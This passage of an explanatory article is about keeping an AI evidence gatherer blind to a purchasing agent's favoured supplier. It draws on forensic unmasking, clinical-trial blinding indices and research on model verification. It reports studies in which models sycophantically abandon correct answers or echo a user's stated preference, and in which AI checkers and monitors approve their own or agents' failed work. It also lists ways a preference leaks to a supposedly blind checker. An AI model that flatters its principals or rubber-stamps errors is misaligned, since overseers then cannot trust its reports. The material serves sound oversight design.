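Forensic scientists have a harder problem, because they need some of the information that may bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to compare the print from the crime scene with the suspect's, but if she studies the suspect's print first, she may see its features in a smudge.

FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and declared themselves "100%" certain. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recount that the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, and that those who verified the match knew a colleague had already declared it. An official review concluded that confirmation bias had contributed to the error. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly in response to the review.

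Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call such an order linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print alone and records what she sees and how confident she is before she looks at the suspect's print. An earlier version let examiners freely revise their first analysis afterwards if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. The rules could also depend on the examiner's original confidence, so that she could revise a tentative judgement fairly easily but might need another examiner's blind review to change a confident one.

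The hospital can use the same rules after the reveal. If the gatherer's dossier attributed two alarm faults to B's pumps with low confidence, the gatherer may add a note that both pumps ran outdated software. If the gatherer was confident about the faults, a second blind gatherer should reread the reports. These rules matter because Wang found that several models changed their figures when given someone's opinion but no new evidence.

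Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the approach to expert decisions in general, because the order in which experts see information can change their decisions. Experts start with the evidence itself, then take other information in an order based on how strongly it pushes them towards a conclusion, how many interpretations it allows and how relevant it is to the task. For example, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says a forensic pathologist should begin with the body. The neutral brief follows the same principle by placing the regulator's records before the sales brochures in the reading order.

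Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is worse. Their suggested ratings show when to withhold information and when to delay it. One examiner's conclusion scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so a second examiner should never see it before reaching her own. A comparison with the suspect's sample also scores 4 for biasing power but only 1 for irrelevance, so she needs the sample, though not at the start. The agent's preference for B is like the first examiner's conclusion, because it is irrelevant to how often B's alarms fail. The fact about the docking stations is more like the suspect's sample, so the hospital can hold it back until the first report is in.

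There is much more evidence for the problem than for this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had discussed the two unmasking procedures "conceptually", and that few laboratories had published accounts of using them. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is still unclear how investigators could apply the expanded version at a crime scene. The FBI's change of practice shows that a laboratory found a fixed order workable, but not how many errors the order prevented.

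Experiments have tested a related measure, the evidence lineup, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with prints from several people without knowing which is the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the lineup 2 for biasing power, compared with 4 for the suspect's print alone, because it makes examiners more conservative. Like the warnings that Shahriar and colleagues gave to code reviewers, a lineup may therefore change how readily people reach a verdict without making their judgements more accurate.

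### The option nobody listed

A blind gatherer can compare the listed pumps fairly and still miss the best option if the purchasing agent drew up the list. The agent may have dropped supplier D because D's quote arrived late. It may also have considered only new pumps, when the hospital could lease some or repair the old ones. The decider would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing from the comparison of A, B and C.

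Chain-of-Verification has this weakness because the model derives its verification questions from the draft. In the task on professions and birthplaces, the two-step version cut the number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question. The number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, even though a typical question had about 600 known answers. Checking where Hillary Clinton was born can remove her from a list but can't add anyone. On the questions with several answers, however, the share of correct answers that the model found rose from 0.38 to 0.46.

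People don't reliably notice that the right answer is missing. In the facial recognition experiment, every candidate was innocent, yet 74 per cent of participants identified one of them as the criminal in the task with similarity scores, and 57 per cent did in the task with background details. A decider with a thorough dossier on three pumps may be similarly inclined to choose one of them.

Before comparing options, the brief-writer searches for every way to meet the purchase request, including leasing, repair and keeping the current pumps for another year. The custodian then merges this list with the agent's shortlist and shuffles the result. The combined list therefore always includes the agent's preferred option but doesn't show which one it is.

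If the agent's shortlist omits the best option in 20 of 100 purchases, a gatherer confined to that shortlist can recommend the best option at most 80 times. If the brief-writer's list also omits it in 20 of 100 purchases, and the omissions are independent, the merged list omits it in only 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the agent and the brief-writer use the same model and search terms, they may overlook the same suppliers, and the brief-writer's list may add almost nothing.

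The brief should also ask the gatherer to name any other pump that meets the specification. The gatherer should run the same eight searches on a pump it finds late as on the others. Otherwise that pump will look safer than the others because nobody has looked for its faults, or riskier because nobody has found its test results.

### Who writes the brief and passes on the dossier

The purchasing agent shouldn't write the brief, even if it's instructed to be neutral. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* describes how people on a team choosing a factory site exaggerate the benefits of a favourite once one emerges, and ask leading questions that support their early views. A model whose context already contains its choice of B may do the same, and the decider would struggle to tell from the dossier which questions were missing.

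A fixed template is the simplest alternative. If the hospital writes its standard questions about medical devices before any particular purchase, the questions can't be slanted towards B, though they may omit something specific to pumps. A separate model that sees only the purchase request can adapt the questions, but it may miss the same things the agent misses. A biomedical engineer is more likely to know that a supplier has changed its name, but she costs more and may already prefer one of the pumps. For a routine order, a template that a separate model adapts is probably enough. A purchase of several hundred pumps justifies an hour of the engineer's time to review the questions and the list of options.

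In forensic laboratories, a case manager does the custodian's job, reading what arrives from the police and deciding what the examiner should see and when. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend a similar go-between for fingerprint searches, in which a computer ranks possible matches. A second analyst runs the search, shuffles the candidates and withholds the rankings until the main examiner has finished her first analysis. If she then changes her mind because of the rankings, she has to document and justify the change.

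The custodian should send the whole dossier to the decider. A program outside both systems has to start the gatherer and collect its report, so that the report doesn't pass through the purchasing agent. The program should also pass any questions from the gatherer to the brief-writer, because the purchasing agent could easily reveal its choice while explaining what the wards need. *Decision-making at the crime scene* recommends that investigators keep systematic records of what they learn before and during an examination. If the custodian logs every message to the gatherer, the decider can check afterwards whether anyone mentioned the choice of B before the dossier was final.

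## What gives the favoured option away?

A gatherer can sometimes work out that the purchasing agent wants B without being told. Any route by which it can do so is a leak. Most leaks are accidental, such as a loaded question, a file in a shared folder or a second request that concerns only B. A gatherer that has guessed the favoured option is in much the same position as one that was told, except that its guess may be wrong and nobody knows it has guessed.

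### Wording and presuppositions

Even a neutral-sounding question such as "Is B's alarm record acceptable?" names one supplier and leaves out the others. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, point out that a yes-or-no question must always name an option. They gave nine open models cases from law, finance and medicine and varied which answer the question mentioned. On multiple-choice questions, which can be worded neutrally, the models scored 55 to 62 per cent with neutral wording, 70 to 90 per cent when the wording favoured the right answer, and 48 to 62 per cent when it favoured a wrong one.

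The harm came mostly from naming a wrong option in the question, which left accuracy between 28 and 61 per cent. When the question stayed open and only came with a misleading reason, accuracy was 67 to 85 per cent. This was higher than with neutral wording, perhaps because the reason drew attention to relevant facts. The models were fairly small and had to answer in a few words, so the effects may not be the same size for a gatherer that reasons at length.

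Questions that all look neutral can still get different rates of agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Asked if one name was the better choice, the models said yes 48 per cent of the time. They said yes 31 per cent of the time if the question first listed both names, and 71 per cent if it asked whether to "go with" one of them. Adding that the user had settled on a name raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, and by 24 points on average. Revealing the favoured option can also reduce agreement with it. Ending the sentence with "right?" made 35 models agree significantly less than the plain question did, and within most model families the newer releases resisted it more. A brief that ends "B is the safest, right?" might therefore make a recent model more critical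 of B.

Wording matters less when the evidence is fixed. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked or, in other runs, whether it didn't. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for answers to a positive and a negative question, so most of the inconsistency was random and the wording added about 4 points. The effect of wording grew over several turns of conversation. A gatherer that also chooses its own sources has more opportunities to be influenced by the wording.

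These experiments show that wording changes answers, but not that the models worked out what the questioner thought. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) comes closer to testing that. A "why" question usually has an unstated contrast. Someone who asks why Sally opened the window may mean "instead of turning on the air conditioning". The models were given 15 such questions, each with three possible contrasts. GPT-5.2 picked the most popular human choice in 10 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 12, while two much smaller models did so in 5 and 6. Random guessing would average 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models don't infer contrasts as people do, because the contrasts the models chose didn't consistently match their own judgements of what was likely to happen. But a model only has to guess the contrast correctly for a question to leak the writer's view. From "Why does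 C need a separate docking station?", it could guess that the writer has in mind a pump that doesn't need one.

The brief-writer can check for such clues by swapping the three suppliers' names throughout the brief. The swap should change only the order of the names, so if a question becomes false or odd, its wording depended on the supplier. This check can't detect a slanted choice of topics.

A hospital with access to a model's probabilities can also measure the effect of a suspect phrase. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, with and without a suggestion, and calls the difference the push. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20 with the neutral brief, and 0.45 and 0.35 with the phrase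 added. The natural logarithm of the ratio falls from 1.10 to 0.25, a push of 0.85 towards B. The model would still choose A, so someone who compared only the final answers would think the phrase was harmless.

### The list of options

If the agent always puts its favourite first in its shortlist and the brief-writer copies that order, the order reveals that B is the favourite. Shuffling the options removes this clue, although their order may still influence the gatherer, as the order of search results did in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

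Uneven detail is harder to spot. B's entry might include a software version and a price of £1,847.50, while A and C are listed at "about £2,000", so someone has evidently asked B for a quote. A form with the same fields for every supplier and rounded prices would hide this. But if the brief-writer deletes B's software version because nobody knows A's, the gatherer may look up recalls for the wrong version. Finding out A's version is better, though it takes longer.

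### Records, memory and files

The purchasing agent may have opened an account on B's customer website to get its quote. If the gatherer inherits the login, it can read B's service bulletins but only the public pages of A and C. Equal access would mean a login for all three suppliers or for none. If A refuses to provide one, the hospital has to either give up useful evidence or leave a clue that the agent favours B. The hospital can still use some of that evidence if it withholds B's bulletins until the gatherer has submitted its first dossier.

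A gatherer that starts with a fresh context may still be able to open a file called "B order final", notes that the software saves between sessions, or a browser history with forty visits to B's website. In clinical trials, people have looked for such clues on purpose. Monaghan and colleagues mention researchers who compared pills or read restricted notes, and participants who met on social media and worked out their treatments together. Gatherers that share a notebook could pool their clues in the same way.

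The remedy is to give the gatherer a separate account with an empty workspace and no saved memory, and to log every file it opens so that the custodian can notice if the separation fails. These measures can't hide what is already public. If the hospital has announced that it intends to buy from B, an ordinary search for B's pumps may find the announcement.

A sealed proposal can still reveal the favoured option if the gatherer can see its hash. If the sealed file contains only the words "supplier B", the gatherer could hash each supplier's name and see which one matches. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, use a similar seal to lock in AI judges' scores before anyone reveals whose work they scored. They prevent this kind of guessing by adding a secret value, called a salt, before computing the hash.

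### A recognisable style

Pardasani and Singh also tested whether AI judges score an answer differently when shown which model wrote it. Seven models scored answers that three of them had written to 58 questions, once with the author's name hidden and once with it shown. No model scored its own answers. On questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, GLM 5.1's scores for the Indian model Sarvam M were 7 points higher when the name was shown. On factual questions, most differences were small.

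This is weak evidence for hiding names. Pardasani and Singh list 36 comparisons between a judge and an author, 18 on factual questions and 18 on subjective ones. Three are significant at the usual threshold, but chance alone would produce about two, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and say many of the results need replication.

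Their warning about style matters more for a blind gatherer. Even with the name hidden, a judge could recognise an author by their style. In the hospital, the purchasing agent might have summarised B's manual under its own neat headings and left A's and C's untouched, which would reveal the pump it had been working on. The custodian should therefore pass on only original documents, or have a separate program summarise all three. The manuals will still differ in style, but those differences don't depend on the agent's choice. Summaries may omit a detail that the gatherer needs, so originals are better if the gatherer has room for them.

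### Traces of preparation

Agents often prepare for an action before anyone approves it. The hospital's agent may have drafted a contract with B, booked B's trainer for the nurses, or reserved £412,300, the exact amount B quoted for the whole order. The budget is the easiest of these clues to overlook, because the gatherer has a good reason to know what the hospital can afford. Rounding it to £450,000 would hide the quote. The agent could also wait for approval before preparing anything, though this would cause some delay.

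Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients and doctors can notice a treatment's side effects. Monaghan and colleagues describe one solution, an active placebo, which is a dummy pill that imitates the drug's expected side effects. The hospital could likewise have the agent draft a contract with every supplier.

Decoys can't hide facts about the hospital. A gatherer that learns about the docking stations, which fit only B's pumps, will suspect that B is the favourite.

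### Follow-up requests

After reading the dossier, the decider might ask the gatherer, "Are you sure about A's alarm rate?" The question contains no evidence, but the gatherer may take it as a sign that someone hoped for a different answer.

Yao and colleagues tested such objections on 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version further trained to be an assistant gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

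Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that expressions of doubt and stated opinions work through different parts of a model. A stated opinion influences the search for an answer from early on, whereas "Are you sure?" activates components that suppress the original correct answer. A model that has learned to ignore stated opinions may therefore still abandon a correct answer when questioned.

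The decider can send follow-up questions through the brief-writer, who asks the same thing about every supplier and gives the task to a new gatherer. The question about A would become "Give the source and the period for each alarm rate." This triples the work for a question that may concern one pump, and the topic can still hint at the favoured option. If the first dossier showed that only B is cheap to service, a follow-up question about servicing suggests that someone wants B.

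### The fact that someone ordered research

When the choice is between buying B's pumps and keeping the old ones, the gatherer may be able to tell which option the agent favours from the request alone. Hospitals rarely order research on a purchase that nobody has suggested. If the agent favours buying in 90 of the 100 cases that lead to research, a gatherer who always guesses "buy" will be right in 90 of them, even if the brief contains no clues.

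The hospital could weaken this inference by ordering the same research when the agent wants to keep the old pumps. If it added 80 such requests, the guess "buy" would be right only 90 times in 180, but the hospital would have paid for 80 dossiers it may not need. If the hospital would review its equipment anyway, a fixed schedule is cheaper, such as ordering research on every pump that turns ten, whatever the agent has proposed. The problem is smaller with three suppliers, because the evidence gatherer can guess from the request that someone wants new pumps, but not which supplier's.

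### Asking the gatherer to guess

Clinical trials can check whether blinding held by asking participants or assessors to guess which treatment the patient received. Most trials never do this, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Similarly, a hospital could ask its evidence gatherer to guess which supplier the agent favours.

The Bang index is a common way to score the answers. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares it with two others. The index for a group is the number of correct guesses minus wrong ones, divided by the number of all answers, including "don't know". It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if there are as many correct guesses as wrong ones. As a rule of thumb, values between −0.2 and 0.2 count as random guessing, though some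 researchers allow up to 0.3.

In one trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analyse, cardiologists could barely tell whether AI or a human sonographer had made the initial reading of a scan. For the AI's readings, they guessed right 557 times, guessed wrong 427 times and were unsure 756 times, so the index was 130 / 1,740, or 0.07. For the sonographers' readings, it was 0.09.

Now suppose the hospital tests its procedure with two suppliers. In 50 runs the agent favours A, and in another 50 it favours B.

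| Favoured option | Gatherer guesses A | Gatherer guesses B | Gatherer names neither | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 10 | (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.40 |
| B | 26 | 14 | 10 | (14 − 26) / 50 = −0.24 |

The gatherer names A in 60 per cent of the runs where the agent favours A and in 52 per cent of those where it favours B. It tends to name A whichever option the agent favours, so only the 8-point difference tracks the agent's choice. The 0.40 is therefore not enough on its own to show that the brief gives the favoured option away.

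Muñoz Laguna and colleagues add the two indices to separate these effects. The sum here is 0.16, because the gatherer names A 8 percentage points more often when the agent favours A, and names B 8 percentage points more often when the agent favours B.

Even those 8 points could be due to chance. With 50 runs in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 27 points. The hospital would need about 600 runs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. That many runs is realistic if the gatherer only has to read a brief and answer one question.

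A trial of acupuncture for diabetic nerve pain shows why both groups are needed. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham version also thought it was real, so their index was −0.81. The two indices sum to only 0.19. Most patients believed they were getting the treatment, a pattern researchers call wishful thinking.

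Muñoz Laguna and colleagues write that beliefs unrelated to the actual treatment often cause negligible bias in a trial's result. If patients in both groups think they received real acupuncture, both may report less pain, and the comparison between the groups stays roughly fair. But when a gatherer compares pumps and always believes the hospital wants A, it may judge A more leniently than B, which distorts the comparison even if nothing has leaked. This bias doesn't follow the agent's choice, so it won't make the gatherer approve whatever the agent proposes.

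A serious leak can also produce a low index. In a hypothetical example from the same article, 15 of 100 people in each group guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know. Both indices are 0.15, which counts as random guessing by the usual rule, even though everyone who guessed was right. The hospital would get this result if a draft contract ended up in the gatherer's folder in 15 per cent of runs. It should compute the index and also read the runs with correct guesses.

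"Don't know" may also be a cautious answer. In a trial of a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the researchers asked undecided patients to guess anyway. Of those who guessed, 48 per cent in the statin groups and 44 per cent in the placebo group named the statin, so most of them probably didn't know. The custodian can press a gatherer in the same way, but a model's account of itself may be unreliable. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that language models were inconsistent, and often too positive, when asked for their impression of a prompt's author, and instead estimated the impressions from the models' internal activity. A gatherer might likewise say "don't know" after picking up a hint that affects its work.

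### What a right guess proves

Researchers disagree about whether these tests are worth running. If a new drug works, patients who recover will tend to guess correctly that they received it, even if the blinding was perfect. Monaghan and colleagues, who cite a 2007 commentary by the epidemiologist David Sackett, write that tests at the end of a trial can't reliably distinguish a failure of blinding from a hunch about whether the treatment works. For such reasons, the 2010 version of the CONSORT guideline stopped recommending them.

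Others still recommend measuring blinding. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*, an article on trials of cannabis-based painkillers, argues that a drug trial that doesn't measure blinding misses a significant source of placebo effects, but acknowledges that there is no agreed way to ask about blinding or analyse the answers. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend choosing a blinding index in advance and reporting its uncertainty instead of declaring that blinding passed or failed.

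When participants or staff guess the treatment well, their guesses alone rarely prove that side effects gave it away, though people usually suspect so. In the statin trial, before anyone pressed them for a guess, 30 per cent of patients on the drug believed they were taking it, compared with 19 per cent of those on placebo. Side effects, a cholesterol test or a hunch could each explain the difference.

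In a trial of disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, something other than side effects probably helped the coordinators identify who was taking the drug. They guessed disulfiram for 58 per cent of the patients who took it and for 33 per cent of those who took a vitamin instead. One disulfiram group took 250 milligrams and another took only 1 milligram, which is probably too little to make a drinker ill. Yet the coordinators guessed disulfiram, at either dose, about equally often for both groups, at 57 per cent for the first and 59 per cent for the second.

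Sackett's objection applies equally to a gatherer that guesses after its research. Suppose the agent picks the better of two pumps 80 per cent of the time, and the gatherer identifies the better pump 70 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. If the gatherer assumes that the agent picked the better pump, its guess is right whenever both are right or both are wrong. Even with no leak, the gatherer therefore guesses correctly in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of cases.

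### Guessing before the search starts

With an AI system, the hospital can ask for a guess before the gatherer has any evidence. The custodian starts a copy of the gatherer with the same brief, asks it which supplier the agent favours, and then deletes it. The gatherer that does the research never sees the question, so the test doesn't prompt it to wonder which supplier the agent favours. If the copies guess correctly more often than chance, research can't be the reason, because they haven't done any. Either the brief gives away the favoured supplier, or the gatherer and the agent share an opinion about the brands, as two systems built on the same model may.

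A second copy can guess again once the dossier is final. Suppose the guesses track the favoured option by 2 points before the search and by 25 afterwards. The brief is then probably sound, and the increase comes either from honest evidence or from something the gatherer found, such as the draft contract. The trial *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* asked patients to guess in the third and seventh weeks and to give their reason each time. The custodian can also ask for reasons and check them against the log of files, which is more reliable than the model's explanation.

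The hospital can separate leaks from good evidence more cleanly by randomising what the agent proposes. In test runs, it randomly tells the agent to propose A in half the runs and B in the other half, then follows its normal procedure. The pumps are the same in both halves, so neither sound research nor a shared opinion of the brands can make the guesses vary with the agent's proposal. Any reliable difference must come from a leak, even if the gatherer guesses after its search. Randomising doesn't resolve Sackett's objection in trials, because the assigned treatment also changes how patients feel, whereas the agent's preference doesn't change the pumps. One weakness of the test is that an agent told to propose B may leave different traces from one that chose B itself.

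## Is a blind gatherer independent if it shares the agent's model?

A blind gatherer that shares the agent's model is not necessarily independent. Two sessions of one model may make the same mistake, as with the recall under B's old company name, even if neither knows what the other chose.

The decider could easily miss this, since agreement between two separate systems looks like strong evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses between two pumps in each of 100 purchases and picks the worse one in 20 of them. A blind gatherer also picks the worse pump in 20. If their mistakes are independent, the gatherer agrees with the agent in 64 of the 80 purchases the agent got right and in 4 of the 20 it got wrong. When the two agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 purchases, or 94 per cent of the time.

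Now suppose the gatherer repeats 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes and adds only 4 of its own. It is still right in 80 purchases, so a test of its accuracy would show no difference. But it now agrees with the agent in 92 purchases, and the shared choice is right in 76 of them, or 83 per cent. The agent alone was right 80 per cent of the time, so the decider learns almost nothing from the agreement.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

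In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat or approve their own errors. They tested six models on questions about images from five medical collections. The models were small (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters) and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Each model answered a question, and the same model then saw the image, question and answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

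On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong answers. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection.

This result alone doesn't show that a model has particular trouble with its own mistakes, because a lenient checker would accept any model's. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They adjusted the 122,364 verdicts for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a checker would accept a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a checker that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would accept 78 per cent of its own at the low end of this range and 93 per cent at the high end.

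In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models' preference for their own answers was 7 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95 per cent interval 2 to 12). This suggests that models share their own errors, beyond any general preference for their own answers. The evidence is good for the six models as a group but weak for any one of them. The models differed widely, Phi-4 showed the opposite difference, and no single model's result remained significant after a correction for running six tests.

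### A fresh attempt that fails the same way

These checkers saw the proposed answer, as an informed gatherer would. To test the blind arrangement, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the same model solve the problem again from the image and the question. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer matched it or was compatible with it in 79.0 per cent of cases.

Few of the other attempts found the right answer. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the fresh attempt corrected 125, or 8 per cent. It repeated the error or stayed compatible with it in 1,138 cases, and gave a different wrong answer or an unclear one in 240. On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin would correct half the errors, but solving the problem again corrected only 13.9 per cent, so the models were repeating their mistakes rather than guessing.

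Jin and colleagues also used the fresh attempt as a check, approving the original answer if the new one matched it. This check accepted about 90 per cent of wrong answers, compared with just over 70 per cent for ordinary checking. A model that judges a proposed answer directly may notice something odd and reject it, but comparing two answers only tests whether they match. If the model misreads a shadow on a scan the same way twice, the answers match and the check approves the mistake.

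The fresh attempt was more useful as an additional check. On one of the five collections, Jin and colleagues accepted an answer only if it passed the ordinary check and matched the fresh attempt. False acceptance fell from 72.5 to 64.9 per cent, but the share of right answers rejected rose from 14.8 to 18.7 per cent.

In the pump example, a gatherer whose mistakes are independent of the agent's contradicts the agent 32 times, and the agent is wrong in 16 of those cases. A gatherer that shares the agent's mistakes contradicts it only 8 times, and the agent is wrong in 4. A disagreement is equally informative in both situations, but much rarer when mistakes are shared. If the gatherer runs on the agent's model, the hospital should therefore take a dossier that counts against B seriously and give little weight to one that supports B.

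### A question that separates two answers

Jin and colleagues then built MirageCheck, a better check that still uses only one model. It rechecks answers that the ordinary check has accepted, such as an answer that a scan shows fluid around the left lung.

1. In a fresh context, the model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. This produces a rival, such as fluid around the right lung.
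2. In the stage called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side of the chest is the fluid?"
3. In the stage called Measure, a fresh session sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the program freezes the record.
4. In the stage called Bind, another session receives the frozen observation and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that the observation supports, without knowing which one the first check accepted. The approval stands only if it picks the accepted answer.

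The next table averages the results over the five collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers a method accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a coin toss scores 50. The method in the third row, from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), has the model write down what it sees before it reads the proposed answer. The share of right answers rejected can be calculated from the other two columns.

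| Method | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 72.9 | 16 | 55.5 |
| Solve again, then compare | 89.6 | 5 | 52.6 |
| Record findings, then judge | 58.9 | 26 | 57.8 |
| MirageCheck | 39.5 | 38 | 61.2 |

(The ordinary check's figure is slightly higher here than the 71.0 per cent above because the paper's own tables differ a little.)

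MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than the best competing method, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones. It raised balanced accuracy, which rejecting answers at random would not do, so the improvement came from more than strictness. Still, its balanced accuracy was 61.2 per cent, which is closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing than to what a reliable check would score.

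On MedXpert-QA, a collection of expert-level questions, MirageCheck didn't help. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the best competitor, 42.2 per cent compared with 56.4, but its balanced accuracy was 51.8 per cent compared with 52.5. Every method's balanced accuracy was close to 50 per cent. The models probably couldn't make out the relevant findings, and if so, asking a better question wouldn't help.

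### How much of the gain came from hiding the answers?

Jin and colleagues removed the stages one at a time on part of one collection. Without Contrast, false acceptance rose from 53.0 to 72.4 per cent. Either removing Measure or replacing Bind with the ordinary method raised it to 68.8 per cent.

Other experiments kept all the stages but revealed information that MirageCheck normally hides. When the observer could see the two competing answers while looking at the image, false acceptance rose by 3.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 5.6). Showing the final-stage session which answer was the original raised false acceptance by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

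On this evidence, asking a question that distinguishes between the answers mattered much more than hiding the answers. But the test may understate the value of hiding them, because the observer saw both answers without learning which one was the proposal, whereas an informed gatherer knows which pump the agent proposes. The change also affected only 361 cases, and all other decisions stayed the same, which dilutes the effect.

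Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck makes about nine calls to the model per case, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. When both methods gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76 per cent of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56 per cent.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that repeated checks by related models achieve so little because the errors that survive the early checks are mostly ones the model can't detect. If a model never detects half of its errors and has an 80 per cent chance of catching each of the others on every check, one check lets 60 per cent of the errors through, two let 52 per cent through, and three let 50.4 per cent through. Further checks would never bring the figure below 50 per cent.

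The same paper cites a more encouraging finding for blinding. When checking their own work, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 per cent of their errors, even though they caught the same errors when they came from outside. Some errors therefore persist only because the model is checking its own work. A fresh context may help with those, but not with errors that come from the model's knowledge or how it interprets evidence.

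### Who should know the proposal?

In the procedure for setting up a blind gatherer, the brief-writer hasn't seen the agent's proposal. This keeps the brief from favouring B, but nobody asks what would decide between B and its closest competitor. In MirageCheck, the session that writes the question knows the competing answers but hasn't seen the evidence, and the session that observes the evidence doesn't know the answers.

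A small experiment by Jin and colleagues supports asking narrow questions, because true information helped only when it bore on the choice. Five models judged claims about where something lay in an image, for example to the left or right of the middle. With no help, they gave a correct verdict in 48 per cent of attempts. The figure fell to 44 per cent with a true but irrelevant fact, such as how high up the thing was, and rose to 57 per cent with the fact that settled the question.

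Suppose the purchasing agent prefers B because its pumps have fewer delivery faults than A's. A brief-writer who knows this can see that the case for B depends on how people classified the incidents. The writer could ask for each supplier's delivery faults per 1,000 pumps, with a separate count of the incidents the manufacturer blamed on users. A writer who hadn't seen the proposal might ask only for the total.

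The question itself could reveal the proposal. Asking it about all three suppliers makes B harder to identify as the favoured option, and a copy of the gatherer can try to guess that option from the brief before the research starts. The hospital can also keep its original procedure and add a targeted round. It first sends out the general brief, written without the proposal. A writer who has seen the proposal then prepares narrower questions for a new blind gatherer. The decider gets answers to these questions and still has one dossier that the proposal couldn't have shaped. The hospital also knows the rival suppliers from the start, so it doesn't have to rely on a fresh attempt by the same model to produce a rival option.

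### Checkers that watch an agent work

Andrade and colleagues studied models that check an agent's many steps rather than one short answer to an image question. They collected about 1,300 attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. A checker model received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and classified the attempt as a success or failure.

The checkers approved too many failed attempts. GPT-5, the best of 14 models and settings, approved 22 per cent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Lite, the worst, approved 66 per cent. For example, when an agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of some type and bought the first search result without comparing prices, checkers often accepted this and wrote out reasons for approving it. Majority voting hardly changed how many failures they caught.

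The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a specialised model called UI-TARS-1.5, so the checkers from the GPT and Qwen families were judging another family's work. They were also too lenient, and Andrade and colleagues conclude that switching to a different model isn't enough to solve the problem. But these checkers weren't blind, because they saw everything the agent had done. Their leniency may have come from that as well as from shared errors.

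The remedy in this study resembles a short period of blindness. Before the checker sees the agent's attempt, it reads the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the attempt against that description. This reduced false acceptance in every model tested, for example from 60 to 35 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 22 to 13 per cent in GPT-5, but nearly all of the models also rejected a few more successful attempts. In a separate test, a web agent completed 45 per cent of its tasks alone, 46 per cent when an ordinary checker supervised it as it worked, and 54 per cent when the two-step checker did.

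Here a model did better when it first thought without seeing the agent's work, yet the medical models did worse when they solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer. The difference may be in what the models wrote down. The medical models wrote a second answer, which can expose an error only if it differs from the proposed one, whereas a description of what a good answer needs can expose an error that the model would have made itself. For example, a model that would have bought the first search result may still write that the buyer should sort by price. This is another reason for the hospital's decider to settle the criteria before opening the dossier.

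### Would a different model help?

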